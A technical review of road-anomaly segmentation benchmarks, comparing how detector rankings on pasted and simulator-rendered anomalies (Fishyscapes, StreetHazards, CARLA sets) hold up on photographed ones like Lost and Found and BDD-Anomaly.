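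The correlation of 0.65 between Static and Lost and Found should therefore not be compared with an ideal of 1, because two sets of photographs can disagree just as much. Six of the detectors listed by Grcić and colleagues also have scores on RoadAnomaly21, the web photographs in SegmentMeIfYouCan. Across those six, however, RoadAnomaly21 correlates better with Lost and Found (0.77), which is also photographed, than with Static (0.60), though six detectors are too few to settle the question.

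### How much a wrong choice costs

The table below gives the size of each comparison and the loss from choosing the Static winner, which is how far its AP on Lost and Found falls below that of the best detector on photographs.

| Comparison | Detectors | ρ | Static winner | Its AP on Lost and Found | Best AP on Lost and Found | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blum and colleagues, hidden images | 11 | 0.65 | Embedding density | 4.3 | 34.3 (Dirichlet DeepLab) | 30.0 |
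| Grcić and colleagues, hidden images | 9 | 0.45 | Outlier head | 31.3 | 43.2 (SynBoost) | 11.9 |
| PEBAL paper, hidden images | 14 | 0.66 | Outlier head | 31.3 | 44.2 (PEBAL) | 12.9 |
| PEBAL paper, public images, WideResNet38 | 10 | 0.65 | PEBAL | 58.8 | 60.6 (SynBoost) | 1.8 |
| PEBAL paper, public images, ResNet101 | 9 | 0.93 | PEBAL | 59.8 | 59.8 (PEBAL) | 0 |

The correlation is a poor guide to the loss, since three of the five rows have almost the same correlation, about 0.65, but losses of 30.0, 12.9 and 1.8 points. The five rows are also not independent tests, because embedding density, softmax and Dirichlet DeepLab appear with the same scores in all three hidden-image rows. The outlier head determines the result in two of those rows. In the public-image rows, which leave out the outlier head, PEBAL wins on Static and loses little or nothing on photographs.

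Some differences between detectors are too small to count as a win or a loss. Across six training seeds in the PEBAL paper, the standard deviation of AP on the public images was 0.6 to 1.9 points on Static and 2.6 to 3.9 on Lost and Found, depending on the outlier classes used. Di Biase and colleagues found a standard deviation of about 5 points on both sets for SynBoost, from five seeds. A 1.8-point loss is therefore within the variation between training runs, and PEBAL, DenseHybrid and SynBoost are effectively tied on the hidden photographs. The 12-point loss with the outlier head is too large for this variation to explain.

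Developers also use test sets for smaller decisions, such as which parts of a detector to keep. SynBoost averages the output of its trained network with simpler uncertainty scores. Without this averaging, its AP fell from 62% to 57% on the public Static images but rose from 55% to 58% on Lost and Found. Both changes are within the variation between seeds, so neither set clearly shows whether averaging helps. In *DenseHybrid*, by contrast, the ranking was the same on both sets, with the combined score ahead of its two components.

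The outlier head shows more clearly that gains on pasted objects may not carry over to photographed ones. Of its several variants on the leaderboard, one scores 84.0% on Static and 30.9% on Lost and Found, and another scores 96.8% and 31.3%. The second variant gained nearly 13 points on pasted objects but only 0.4 on photographs. A team testing only on Static would have seen a large improvement.

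### When nearly everyone scores above 90

AP can't exceed 100%, so a test is saturated once several detectors score close to that. It can still separate bad detectors from good ones, but the differences among the good ones are about as small as the differences between training runs.

Static has reached this point. PEBAL scored 92.4% in 2021. *OoDDINO* (2025), which refines anomaly detection from coarse regions to pixels, reports 95.3% for itself and 92.5% for RPL, the method of *Residual Pattern Learning* (2023). The 0.1-point difference between PEBAL and RPL is well within the spread of PEBAL's own training runs. The outlier head scored 96.8% in 2021, so newer methods had little room to improve on it by this measure. On the hidden photographs, it had already fallen behind PEBAL, DenseHybrid and SynBoost.

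*OoDDINO* reports a gain of 2.8 points of AP over RPL on Static. This reduces the distance to a perfect score from 7.5 to 4.7 points, or by more than a third, so the gain means more at 92% than it would at 50%. It is still hard to tell whether the gain comes from better detection of unknown objects or from a better match to the borders of the pasted ones.

*Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (March 2026) presents VL-Anomaly, which adds knowledge from a model trained on images and text to an earlier detector, Mask2Anomaly. On the public Static images, VL-Anomaly raises AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, by 0.4 points to 98.7%, but on Lost and Found it raises AP by 23.5 points to 69.5%. A developer who tested only on Static might have decided the idea wasn't worth pursuing.

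The contrast between 0.4 and 23.5 comes partly from comparing two different metrics. On Lost and Found, AUROC rises by only 2.4 points, from 93.6% to 96.0%. The remaining error (100% minus AUROC) falls by about a quarter on Static, from 1.7 to 1.3 points, and by more than a third on Lost and Found, from 6.4 to 4.0. The photographs still show the larger improvement, but by a smaller margin.

Saturation also makes rank correlation less reliable. If five detectors have an AP between 92% and 96% on Static, retraining them with other random seeds could change their order, and with it the correlation with any other test. A low correlation among such detectors may arise because Static no longer measures the differences between them, so it doesn't prove that pasted objects give misleading rankings. The early tables don't have this problem, because scores on Static then ranged from 13% to 62%. Even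 so, the winner on Static came fifth on photographs.

Researchers still use both sets. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (July 2026) shows examples from Static alongside those from Lost and Found and three other photographed sets. Lost and Found may not stay informative for long either. *OoDDINO* reports an AP of 93.1% on it, with an FPR95 of 0.06%. If that score comes from the 100 public images, it covers only seven different anomalies, and a detector could reach it while still missing most of what can lie on a road.

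## How was StreetHazards rendered, and did its rankings hold on real driving images?

StreetHazards is the best-known set of rendered anomalies. Hendrycks and colleagues paired it from the start with BDD-Anomaly, a set of real driving images in which motorcycles, trains and bicycles serve as the unknown objects. They tested six detection methods on both sets. MaxLogit came first on each, and the two rankings had a correlation of 0.66 by average precision (AP). In a later comparison of twelve detector variants, the correlation was 0.93 to 0.97 by AP, but the rankings hardly agreed by false-alarm rate.

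### Six towns and 250 models

Hendrycks and colleagues used six of CARLA's separate towns. Three towns provided 5,125 training images, a fourth provided 1,031 validation images, and the last two provided the 1,500 test images. Anomalies appear only in the test images, so a developer who keeps to this split cannot tune a detector on them. The test towns are also new to the network, although Bogdoll and colleagues note that CARLA's towns vary only slightly and follow the same theme.

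CARLA runs on the Unreal Engine, a game engine that computes how light falls on everything in a scene. Hendrycks and colleagues spent several months adapting both programs so that they could insert a foreign 3D model at any location and have the engine draw it in the same light and weather as the surrounding street. This avoids the mismatched light and hard edges that they criticise in pasted objects.

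StreetHazards uses 250 models from two libraries of 3D objects, including kangaroos, whales, bathtubs, pirate ships, missiles and a lunar module. It leaves out things that the simulated towns already contain, such as trees and playground equipment. The objects are much more varied than those in the photographs available at the time. Hendrycks and colleagues count 35 different objects in the original Lost and Found recordings, and only nine of them are new to a detector trained on that dataset's own training images.

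Rendering solves the lighting problem but not the problems of size and placement. Hendrycks and colleagues warn at the end of an appendix that the objects may not have their natural scale or appear where they normally would. Their list of objects includes a drinking glass, and one as tall as a car would give a detector thousands more pixels than a real glass. Bogdoll and colleagues looked through the images and found that the objects are often implausibly placed or unrealistically sized, and that most are in parts of the scene that don't matter for driving. *Detecting Anomalies in Semantic Segmentation with Prototypes* (Fontanel, Cermelli and colleagues, 2021) describes the placement as an attempt at plausible road scenes, which is more than the dataset's makers claim.

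### A network trained in the simulator

Hendrycks and colleagues also trained the segmentation network on simulated images from the three training towns, with 12 classes: background, road, street lines, traffic signs, sidewalk, pedestrian, vehicle, building, wall, pole, fence and vegetation. A real car would use a network trained on photographs, usually with more classes.

StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly each have their own training images and class list, so each needs its own network. A good result on StreetHazards is therefore evidence for a method, such as MaxLogit, but little evidence about any particular detector a car could use. In Fishyscapes, by contrast, one network trained on Cityscapes can run on both the pasted and the photographed objects, so the two scores describe the same detector.

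The network trained on simulated images also makes many mistakes on the classes it was trained on. Fontanel and colleagues report an intersection over union of 92.5% for road in the test towns, but only 30.3% for traffic signs and 22.3% for poles. This affects the anomaly scores because many methods flag pixels where the network's predictions are uncertain, which causes false alarms on ordinary objects such as poles. *Probing Contextual Diversity for Dense Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Galesso, Bravo and colleagues, 2022) shows a StreetHazards image in which its detector falsely flags an ordinary street sign.

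### BDD-Anomaly

BDD-Anomaly comes from BDD100K, a large collection of driving images from the United States. Hendrycks and colleagues withheld three of its 18 classes (motorcycle, train and bicycle) and moved every image that shows one of them into the test set. The resulting split has 6,280 images for training, 910 for validation and 810 for testing. The anomalies fill 0.83% of an image on average, compared with 0.11% in Lost and Found.

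The photographs in BDD-Anomaly contain no artificial objects, but their anomalies are ordinary traffic and vary much less than the 250 3D models in StreetHazards. BDD100K has labels for 10,229 bicycles and 4,296 motorcycles but only 180 trains, so a score on BDD-Anomaly probably mostly reflects how well a method finds two-wheelers. StreetHazards also includes models of motorcycles and trains, so the two sets overlap a little.

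Grcić, Bevandić and Segvić (2020), in *Dense open-set recognition with synthetic outliers generated by Real NVP*, object that some of the withheld classes look too much like classes the network knows. Labelling a train as a bus is a sensible guess, but the test penalises it as much as labelling the train as a person. Their paper describes an older version of BDD-Anomaly with 361 test images and only motorcycles and trains as anomalies. Bicycles were still a known class in that version, so a motorcycle could easily pass for one. Withholding bicycles too removes that problem, but trains still resemble buses. Scores from the two versions aren't comparable, although both are called BDD-Anomaly.

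Their own alternative, Vistas-NP, uses street photographs from Mapillary Vistas and holds out a whole category, all people and riders, as the anomalies. This gives 11,167 test images with anomalies that resemble no remaining class. But the set is also unrealistic in one way, because a network used in a real car would be trained to recognise people.

### Six methods on both sets

Hendrycks and colleagues compared six methods, including the familiar softmax confidence, Monte Carlo dropout and MaxLogit. Another, the "confidence branch", is an extra output trained to estimate the network's confidence in its prediction. The "background" method uses the probability of the background class as the anomaly score, on the assumption that this class contains whatever fits no other class. The autoencoder is a separate network that learns to compress and reconstruct ordinary street images, and it gives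 a pixel a high anomaly score where the reconstruction differs from the original.

The table gives each method's score in percent, with its rank in brackets.

| Method | AP, StreetHazards | AP, BDD-Anomaly | FPR95, StreetHazards | FPR95, BDD-Anomaly | AUROC, StreetHazards | AUROC, BDD-Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxLogit | 10.6 (1) | 5.4 (1) | 26.5 (1) | 14.0 (1) | 89.3 (1) | 92.6 (1) |
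| Softmax confidence | 6.6 (3) | 3.7 (4) | 33.7 (2) | 24.5 (3) | 87.7 (2) | 87.7 (3) |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 7.5 (2) | 4.3 (2) | 79.4 (5) | 16.6 (2) | 69.9 (3) | 90.8 (2) |
| Confidence branch | 1.5 (6) | 3.9 (3) | 68.4 (3) | 25.6 (4) | 65.7 (5) | 85.6 (4) |
| Background class | 4.5 (4) | 1.1 (5) | 69.0 (4) | 40.1 (5) | 58.6 (6) | 69.7 (5) |
| Autoencoder | 2.2 (5) | 0.7 (6) | 91.7 (6) | 74.1 (6) | 66.1 (4) | 64.0 (6) |

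The squared rank differences sum to 12 for AP and for FPR95 and to 8 for AUROC. The rank correlations are therefore

ρ = 1 − (6 × 12) / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.66 for AP and FPR95, and

ρ = 1 − (6 × 8) / (6 × 35) ≈ 0.77 for AUROC.

Six methods are too few to establish much. Of the 720 possible orders, 63 give a correlation of 0.66 or more, so two unrelated rankings would agree this well about one time in eleven. For 0.77, the chance is about one in twenty. The three metrics aren't independent evidence, because all of them are computed from the same anomaly scores.

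Under each metric, the simulator and photograph rankings differ because of one method. By FPR95, Monte Carlo dropout is fifth in the simulator and second on the photographs, while the other five methods have the same order on both sets. By AP, Monte Carlo dropout is second on both sets, but the confidence branch moves from last in the simulator to third on the photographs, and the other five methods again keep the same order. The correlation is 0.66 under either metric, and would have been 1 if Hendrycks and colleagues had left out the method that moved.

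A developer who tested only in the simulator would have had reason enough to reject the dropout method, which flags 79.4% of the ordinary street there in order to catch 95% of the anomaly pixels. On the photographs, its false-alarm rate is 16.6%, close to MaxLogit's 14.0%. Hendrycks and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possibility is that the network consistently mistakes parts of some 3D models for a known class. The repeated runs would then agree with each other, and the method would give those pixels low anomaly scores. This would raise FPR95, which depends on the anomaly pixels that are hardest to detect.

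Hendrycks and colleagues write that all the methods do substantially better than chance, but the autoencoder's AP on BDD-Anomaly is 0.7%. Random scores would give about 0.83%, the average share of anomalous pixels.

### Why MaxLogit may have won on both

MaxLogit's win is more convincing than the correlation, because Hendrycks and colleagues explain it in a way that should apply to photographs as well as simulated streets. At the border between two known classes, a network often gives both similar scores, so softmax confidence drops. The largest logit can stay high across the border, because one class's logit rises as the other's falls.

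In an invented example with only two classes, road and sidewalk, a pixel in the middle of the road has logits of 10 and 2, a pixel on the kerb has 8 and 8, and a pixel on an unknown object has 3 and 1. The softmax confidence is almost 1 for the road, 0.5 for the kerb and 0.88 for the object, so a detector based on it gives the kerb a higher anomaly score than the object. MaxLogit uses the largest logits, which are 10, 8 and 3, and correctly gives the object the highest anomaly score.

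Kerbs, rooflines and car outlines appear both in CARLA and on real streets in California, so an advantage at class borders should carry over. In the paper's example images, both methods raise false alarms along object outlines, but MaxLogit raises fewer, which fits this explanation.

### One threshold per image

Hendrycks and colleagues computed each metric separately for every image, and the table reports the averages. This makes a detector look better if its anomaly scores shift from one image to the next.

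Suppose a test has two 1,000-pixel images, each with 20 pixels that belong to a crate. In the first image, the crate scores 0.9, half of the inliers score 0.5 and the other half score 0.1. In the second, darker image, the crate scores 0.4 and all inliers score 0.2. The crate has the highest score in each image, so averaged over the two images, AP is 100% and FPR95 is 0%.

A car has to use the same threshold on every street. Detecting both crates requires a threshold of 0.4, which also flags 490 of the 1,960 inlier pixels. The FPR95 over both images is therefore 25%, and the AP falls to 54%. Averaging per-image scores hides this problem because each image gets its own threshold, chosen using the ground-truth labels.

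The averaging also requires at least one anomaly in every image, since recall is undefined without one. Such a test can't measure how often a detector raises false alarms on streets without anomalies, where cars do nearly all their driving.

Grcić and colleagues followed the same procedure for StreetHazards in 2020, so an AP on StreetHazards isn't comparable with an AP on Fishyscapes, even for the same method. The rank correlations above aren't affected in the same way, because Hendrycks and colleagues averaged on both sets.

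### Twelve variants, and two answers

Galesso and colleagues provide a larger comparison, which includes their own method, MOoSe. It adds several prediction heads to a segmentation network. Each head uses a different amount of the surrounding scene, and their predictions tend to differ on unfamiliar objects. The comparison covers four designs, which are a single network, a network with several ordinary heads, an ensemble of five complete networks, and MOoSe. Each is paired with three anomaly scores (softmax confidence, entropy and MaxLogit), for a total of twelve variants. The team tested every variant with two segmentation architectures, DeepLabV3 and PSPNet, and trained separate networks for StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly.

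The table below gives the rank correlations computed from their results, and what happens to a developer who picks the winner on StreetHazards.

| Architecture | Metric | ρ | Winner on StreetHazards | Its score on BDD-Anomaly | Best score on BDD-Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabV3 | AP | 0.97 | MOoSe with entropy | 12.6 | 12.6 |
| PSPNet | AP | 0.93 | MOoSe with MaxLogit | 12.9 | 12.9 |
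| DeepLabV3 | FPR95 | 0.15 | MOoSe with MaxLogit | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| PSPNet | FPR95 | −0.11 | Five networks with entropy | 18.8 | 13.9 |

The AP rankings of the variants are nearly identical on the simulated images and the real photographs, and the same variant ranks first on both. The FPR95 rankings are practically unrelated. For DeepLabV3, the variant with the best FPR95 on the simulated images is still the best on the photographs, but for PSPNet it produces about five more false alarms per hundred inlier pixels on the photographs than the best variant.

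Part of the low correlation is probably noise. With DeepLabV3, eleven of the twelve variants have an FPR95 between 19.9% and 23.3% on StreetHazards, and differences this small could change with another training run. The PSPNet results are harder to explain as noise. The three MaxLogit variants without MOoSe are the worst three on StreetHazards, at 25.8% to 28.3%, while every other variant is below 22.5%. On the photographs, the same three rank second, third and fourth.

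Hendrycks and colleagues found that MaxLogit beat softmax confidence on both sets and by every metric, but the single-network results of Galesso and colleagues only partly agree. MaxLogit again has the higher AP on both sets, by 3.7 to 4.5 points. Its false-alarm rate (FPR95) is clearly lower on BDD-Anomaly but higher on StreetHazards, by 0.9 points with DeepLabV3 and 5.7 points with PSPNet.

The high AP correlations also deserve less weight because the twelve variants combine only four designs and three scores. Softmax confidence ranks below entropy in every design on both sets, and MOoSe nearly always improves on the single network, so these few patterns account for most of the agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues compared methods that work quite differently, and their AP rankings agreed less.

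Galesso and colleagues also tested some of the variants on photographed obstacles, using a different network, DeepLabV3+, trained on real street images. Six variants, the single network and MOoSe with each of the three scores, have results on both StreetHazards and Lost and Found. The correlation between the two datasets is 0.94 by both AP and FPR95. The FPR95 agreement is weaker than it looks, since the three single-network variants differ by only 0.12 points on Lost and Found. On the Road Anomaly photographs, the FPR95 correlation with StreetHazards is 0.66, and the single network with MaxLogit ranks third of the six, compared with last on StreetHazards.

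### Improving one detector

The 2020 paper by Grcić and colleagues covers a narrower decision, the choice among five versions of one detector. The first is a plain network with softmax confidence. The second is the same network after training on artificial outliers, which the team created with a generative model and pasted into the training images. The other three compute the trained network's score differently, by using entropy, dividing the logits by a constant before the softmax, or both.

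AP ranks the five versions in the same order on StreetHazards, the pasted animals of WD-Pascal and the photographs of Vistas-NP. A random order of five would match a given one only 1 time in 120. Four of the versions also have scores on Fishyscapes Lost and Found, and AP ranks them in the same order there. By FPR95, the correlation between StreetHazards and Lost and Found for these four is 0.4. The version that divides the logits by ten and uses softmax confidence has the lowest false-alarm rate on the photographs but the third lowest on StreetHazards.

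The pattern is similar to that in the larger comparison. A developer has some reason to trust StreetHazards for testing whether a change to one detector raises its AP. Using it to choose between unrelated methods or to set a limit on false alarms is riskier. This reading rests on few papers, and most of the comparisons use BDD-Anomaly as the photographed set, where the anomalies include bicycles and motorcycles.

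### Results from the simulator alone

Some papers never compare results on StreetHazards with results on photographs. Galesso and colleagues list StreetHazards scores for five rival methods, only two of which also have BDD-Anomaly scores. *Consensus Synergizes with Memory* is an exception among papers from 2021, testing its method on StreetHazards, Fishyscapes Static, Lost and Found and Road Anomaly.

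Fontanel and colleagues tested their detector, PAnS, only on StreetHazards. PAnS learns a prototype (a typical feature vector) for each class and flags pixels that resemble none of the prototypes. The researchers claim a new state of the art, with the best AUROC (91.1%) and FPR95 (23.2%) among the six methods in their table. PAnS has a slightly lower AP than SynthCP, a resynthesis method (8.8% against 9.3%).

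The table leaves out MaxLogit, which has an AP of 10.6% on StreetHazards in the results of Hendrycks and colleagues, higher than both PAnS and SynthCP. Elsewhere in the paper, Fontanel and colleagues test the raw class scores of an ordinary classifier, which is essentially MaxLogit. Its FPR95 is only about one point worse than that of PAnS, while SynthCP's is about five points worse. So even within the simulator, the gain from prototypes is smaller than the main table suggests, and the paper doesn't test whether any of it remains on real photographs.

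StreetHazards may also be losing prominence in the field. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of road safety datasets, has a section on anomaly segmentation that analyses Lost and Found, Road Anomaly, RoadAnomaly21 and Fishyscapes but not StreetHazards.

### Other sets made in simulators

CARLA-WildLife (2022) corrects some weaknesses of StreetHazards. According to Bogdoll and colleagues, it has 1,210 video frames with 18 types of anomaly, such as dogs, bags and traffic cones, all on the road ahead. A newer version of the Unreal Engine makes the images more realistic. The scenes contain no other vehicles or people, and the weather is always clear. Pixels outside the road are void, so the set tests only whether a detector can separate an object from the road surface. Its photographed counterpart, Street Obstacle Sequences, has 1,129 labelled frames and 13 types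 of object. Because the two sets share a design, they would be a better pair for comparing rankings than StreetHazards and BDD-Anomaly.

*Latency-aware Road Anomaly Segmentation in Videos* (Tian, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reports that another synthetic set, MUAD, has 10,413 frames, of which 1,668 contain anomalies. Tian and colleagues made a much larger set of 120,000 frames from seven towns in the CARLA simulator. A modified version of the simulator places 21 types of object between 10 and 50 metres in front of the moving car.

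With the video, unlike with single photographs, Tian and colleagues can compare a detector's output with the correct answer at the moment the computation finishes, after the car has moved. PEBAL takes 587 milliseconds per frame on their hardware, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 8 metres. PEBAL's AP falls from 52.5% to 16.7% in this test. RPL takes 19 milliseconds, and its AP falls only from 64.7% to 61.8%.

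Tian and colleagues also tried to make the rendered frames look more like photographs by training a generative adversarial network (GAN) to redraw each frame in the style of a photographed dataset. In their GAN, one network alters images while a second rates how real they look. The first network also receives the simulator's data on depth, surface direction and material, which helps it keep the shapes in the scene unchanged. The team produced one version in the style of Cityscapes and one in the style of nuScenes, another driving dataset.

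They then ran five methods on all three versions. GMMSeg, the only new method here, models the features of each class as a mixture of bell curves. The table gives AP, averaged over frames, with ranks in brackets.

| Method | Original CARLA frames | Cityscapes style | nuScenes style |
|---|---|---|---|
| SML | 67.4 (1) | 38.4 (3) | 25.8 (4) |
| RPL | 64.7 (2) | 70.5 (1) | 69.4 (1) |
| PEBAL | 52.5 (3) | 32.5 (4) | 35.9 (2) |
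| DenseHybrid | 38.1 (4) | 45.0 (2) | 34.0 (3) |
| GMMSeg | 2.0 (5) | 1.9 (5) | 2.1 (5) |

All three columns use the same streets and objects, and only their appearance differs. The ranking on the original frames has a correlation of only 0.5 with the ranking in Cityscapes style and 0.4 with the ranking in nuScenes style. SML loses more than 40 points between the first column and the last, while RPL gains a few. A developer would choose SML based on the original frames but RPL based on either redrawn version.

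The scores appear to come from only 20 ten-second clips, because Tian and colleagues set aside the other 200 for training. Neighbouring frames at 60 per second are almost identical, so the set contains far fewer independent scenes than frames. The comparison also covers only five methods, compared with six in Hendrycks and colleagues.

Tian and colleagues didn't run the five methods on photographs, but three of them have scores on the hidden photographs of Fishyscapes Lost and Found. PEBAL and DenseHybrid both score about 44% there, and SML scores about 13 points lower. On the original CARLA frames, SML scores higher than both. In nuScenes style it trails both, as it does on the photographs. In Cityscapes style it ranks between them, even though Lost and Found was recorded with the same camera setup as Cityscapes.

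## Were detectors finding the objects or the traces of editing?

Some detectors were probably finding both. When Blum and colleagues improved the blending in Fishyscapes Web in June 2019, detectors that use embeddings lost up to 37 points of AP, while all the others held steady or gained. Detectors trained on pasted patches can find photographed objects, which have no pasted borders, but they find pasted ones far more reliably. The evidence is indirect because other aspects of the test images changed along with the editing.

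### The lighting objection

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that wrong edges, orientation and lighting "trivialize the task" of finding a pasted object. They estimated the direction of the light by hand on different parts of a Fishyscapes image and a StreetHazards image, and marked it with arrows. In the Fishyscapes image, the light on the object doesn't match the light on the street. They add that programs for detecting manipulated photographs are good at finding such objects.

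The arrows show that the lighting cue exists, but a detector may not use it. Forensic programs are designed to detect inconsistent lighting, whereas a segmentation network is trained to distinguish classes such as road and car. It may therefore produce the same logits for a cow lit from the wrong side as for one lit correctly.

The cues don't make the task trivial for every detector. On the March 2019 version of Web, softmax confidence has an AP of only 17.7%, and Dirichlet DeepLab has to flag 93.6% of the inlier pixels to catch 95% of the anomaly pixels, which is hardly better than random guessing. But detectors that do well on pasted objects may still get part of their score from the editing.

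In their reply, Blum and colleagues don't claim that pasted objects are free of such flaws. They describe a trade-off between the consistent lighting of rendered objects and the larger supply of objects for pasting. They also criticise StreetHazards for lacking open-world testing, which uses objects that nobody could have prepared for. These points concern which kind of test set is more useful, not whether detectors exploit the editing. The best evidence on that question comes from their own results on Fishyscapes Web.

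### Before and after June 2019

The June 2019 version of Web matched the colours of the pasted objects more closely to the street and added motion blur, depth blur and glow. Blum and colleagues ran the same eleven detectors on the March and June versions.

| Detector | Uses embeddings | AP, March | AP, June | Change | FPR95, March | FPR95, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding density, minimum NLL | yes | 78.9 | 41.9 | −37.0 | 9.3 | 47.1 |
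| Embedding density, logistic regression | yes | 73.2 | 40.4 | −32.8 | 6.0 | 26.5 |
| Embedding density, single layer | yes | 61.2 | 30.4 | −30.8 | 10.8 | 34.6 |
| kNN, density | yes | 50.4 | 36.5 | −13.9 | 13.7 | 33.1 |
| kNN, relative class density | yes | 20.4 | 16.1 | −4.3 | – | – |
| Softmax maximum probability | no | 17.7 | 17.8 | +0.1 | 33.6 | 38.1 |
| Softmax entropy | no | 23.6 | 23.8 | +0.2 | 33.4 | 37.8 |
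| Bayesian DeepLab | no | 52.1 | 54.7 | +2.6 | 15.9 | 15.3 |
| Void classifier | no | 52.9 | 56.8 | +3.9 | 13.3 | 14.7 |
| Void training, maximum entropy | no | 33.8 | 43.9 | +10.1 | 21.8 | 20.6 |
| Dirichlet DeepLab | no | 27.7 | 43.6 | +15.9 | 93.6 | 78.2 |

All five embedding detectors lost AP and none of the other six did. The base rate rose from 2.6% to 2.8%, so it can't explain the losses. The eleven detectors belong to only six kinds, so the split is weaker evidence than it would be if they were all independent. If two of the six kinds had lost AP by chance, the probability that they were the two embedding kinds would be one in fifteen.

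Embedding detectors could plausibly be finding traces of editing instead of the objects themselves, because they react to anything rare in unedited Cityscapes photographs. This includes unfamiliar shapes, but also objects that lack the motion blur of the street around them.

An appendix by Blum and colleagues gives similar evidence. They used the kNN density score to find pixels the segmentation network had misclassified in photographs that included fog and unusual street scenes. The score did about as well as softmax confidence (an AP of 68.0% against 67.4%). They took this as a hint that embedding methods may also react to image noise unlike anything in the training data.

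*Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them* (2020) reports a related weakness in detectors that model the likelihood of features. They get much worse on road surfaces that differ from the training images, because they treat the new textures as anomalies. But the paper reports the same weakness in Bayesian networks, and Bayesian DeepLab didn't get worse with the new blending.

The objects also changed between March and June, since each version of Web has new pictures. If the June objects had been harder to detect, the other detectors should have lost AP too, but they gained up to 16 points. The June objects could still have been harder for embedding detectors alone, but the results on Static make this less likely. Blum and colleagues mention updating the blending only for Static's public images, so the hidden ones probably have the older blending. Embedding detectors again take the first two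 places on those hidden images. They therefore led on two unrelated collections of objects, both probably with the older blending, and lost the lead when the blending improved.

Some of the lost AP may also have come from detecting unusual colours, which the new colour step makes less distinct. Unusual colour is a fair reason to flag an object. The June update changed the colours, blurs and glow together, so the scores can't show which of them the embedding detectors relied on.

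In 2019, Blum and colleagues concluded only that embedding methods are "sensitive to visual appearance". In the journal version, they write that these methods were picking up blending artefacts in March 2019. The more cautious 2019 wording fits the data better. Neither version reports the cleaner experiment of pasting the same objects at the same positions with both pasting procedures.

The June ranking is closer than the March ranking to the ranking on photographs. The rank correlation with AP on the hidden Lost and Found images is 0.51 for the March version and 0.69 for the June version (the squared rank differences sum to 108 and 68). Minimum NLL fell from first place to fifth, which is also its place on Lost and Found. The void classifier, now first, is second on the photographs, though 24 points behind Dirichlet DeepLab. With eleven detectors, the increase in correlation could easily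 be chance, but an increase is what one would expect if better blending makes a better test.

### What the pasted cars revealed

Blended inliers, ordinary cars and people pasted in as a control, were added to Web in January 2020. Blum and colleagues plotted the AP of each kind of detector over five versions of Web and saw no effect of the blended inliers on the embedding methods. They concluded that the June blending appears to have fixed the problem.

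The check came too late to test the older blending, because no version of Web combined blended inliers with the March procedure. The claim that embedding methods were reacting to artefacts in March therefore still depends on the drop in June.

The check is also weak for detectors with a low AP. Suppose that a detector flags t anomaly pixels and f inlier pixels at some threshold, so its precision is t/(t + f). Now replace the anomaly with a pasted car of the same size in half of the images. Only t/2 flagged anomaly pixels remain. A detector that ignores the cars has a precision of

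(t/2) / (t/2 + f) = t/(t + 2f).

A detector that flags the cars as readily as the anomalies also has t/2 false alarms on cars, so its precision is

(t/2) / (t/2 + t/2 + f) = ½ × t/(t + f),

exactly half of what it was.

| Precision before | After, if the detector ignores the cars | After, if it flags them like anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 45% |
| 42% | 27% | 21% |

The two cases differ widely for a detector with 90% AP, but by only six points for one with 42%, about what the minimum-NLL detector scored in June 2019. New objects in each version can easily shift AP by that much. Precision falls in both cases, so Blum and colleagues presumably mean that the embedding methods showed no drop beyond the general trend.

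The check misses some cues entirely. The cars did not go through the random placement or the colour step, and the borders may also differ. Many web pictures already have gradual transparency at the edge, whereas a car cut out along its Cityscapes label needs artificial smoothing. The check does cover missing shadows and mismatched light, since a car pasted into another photograph has the same problems.

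The pasted cars come from the Cityscapes training images. This matters most for the density model, which Blum and colleagues fitted to embeddings from those images. The model could therefore treat a pasted car as normal even if slight traces of editing still raise its score on unknown objects.

The arithmetic is more useful for strong detectors. The outlier head, a detector by Bevandić and colleagues trained on pasted patches, has an AP of 96.8% on Static, which contains no blended inliers. If adding pasted cars as blended inliers were the only change, AP should fall to about 94% for a detector that ignores them and to about 48% for one that scores them like anomalies. On the October 2020 version of Web, which includes the cars, the outlier head scored 64.0%. This drop is larger than expected for a detector that ignores the cars, but the objects and the blending also differ from Static, so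 part of it may be unrelated to editing.

### Training on pasted patches

The question applies especially to the outlier head, because it learns from pasted patches. Bevandić and colleagues found in 2019 that pasting outlier images into street scenes during training raised AP on WD-Pascal, the set of pasted animals, from about 3% to 46%. In *Dense open-set recognition based on training with noisy negative images* (2021), Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues repeated the test and averaged over 50 random versions of the test set. They also measured AP on WD-LSUN, where the outliers are whole photographs of other kinds of scene.

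| Detector | Outlier images in training | AP, whole foreign photographs | AP, pasted animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | none | 55.6 ± 0.8 | 5.0 ± 0.5 |
| Two heads | whole images only | 98.9 ± 0.0 | 3.5 ± 0.6 |
| Two heads | with pasting | 99.3 ± 0.0 | 34.9 ± 6.8 |
| Softmax confidence | with pasting | 99.5 ± 0.0 | 33.8 ± 5.1 |
| One yes-or-no output per class | with pasting | 98.8 ± 0.1 | 49.1 ± 5.6 |

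"Two heads" refers to the outlier head design. Without pasting, it recognises almost every foreign photograph but is no better at finding an animal in a street than a network trained without outliers. With pasting, its AP on the animals is ten times as high. The same design scored 46.8% in 2019, well above the new average of 34.9%, which shows how much the score depends on which animals are pasted where.

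Pasting may help because a network trained on whole images can give one answer for the entire picture, while mixed images force it to classify each region separately. But the network may also have learned to detect the patches themselves, which are rectangles with hard edges and a different image quality from the street, pasted in with no blending described. The WD-Pascal animals are pasted too, so both kinds of learning improve results on this test.

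Photographed and rendered anomalies have no pasted edges, so they can help show whether a detector finds objects or traces of editing. Bevandić and colleagues tested a network without outlier training and two versions of the outlier head, one trained on patches of a fixed size (about 5% of the street image) and the other on patches of random sizes (0.1% to 10%). The table gives AP, with FPR95 in brackets.

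| Test set | Softmax confidence, no outlier training | Outlier head, fixed patch size | Outlier head, random patch sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found, public images | 7.8 (26.6) | 25.4 (90.0) | 36.9 (20.0) |
| StreetHazards | 7.3 (38.1) | 18.6 (79.1) | 19.7 (56.2) |
| Lost and Found, hidden images | – | 15.7 (76.9) | 21.2 (36.9) |
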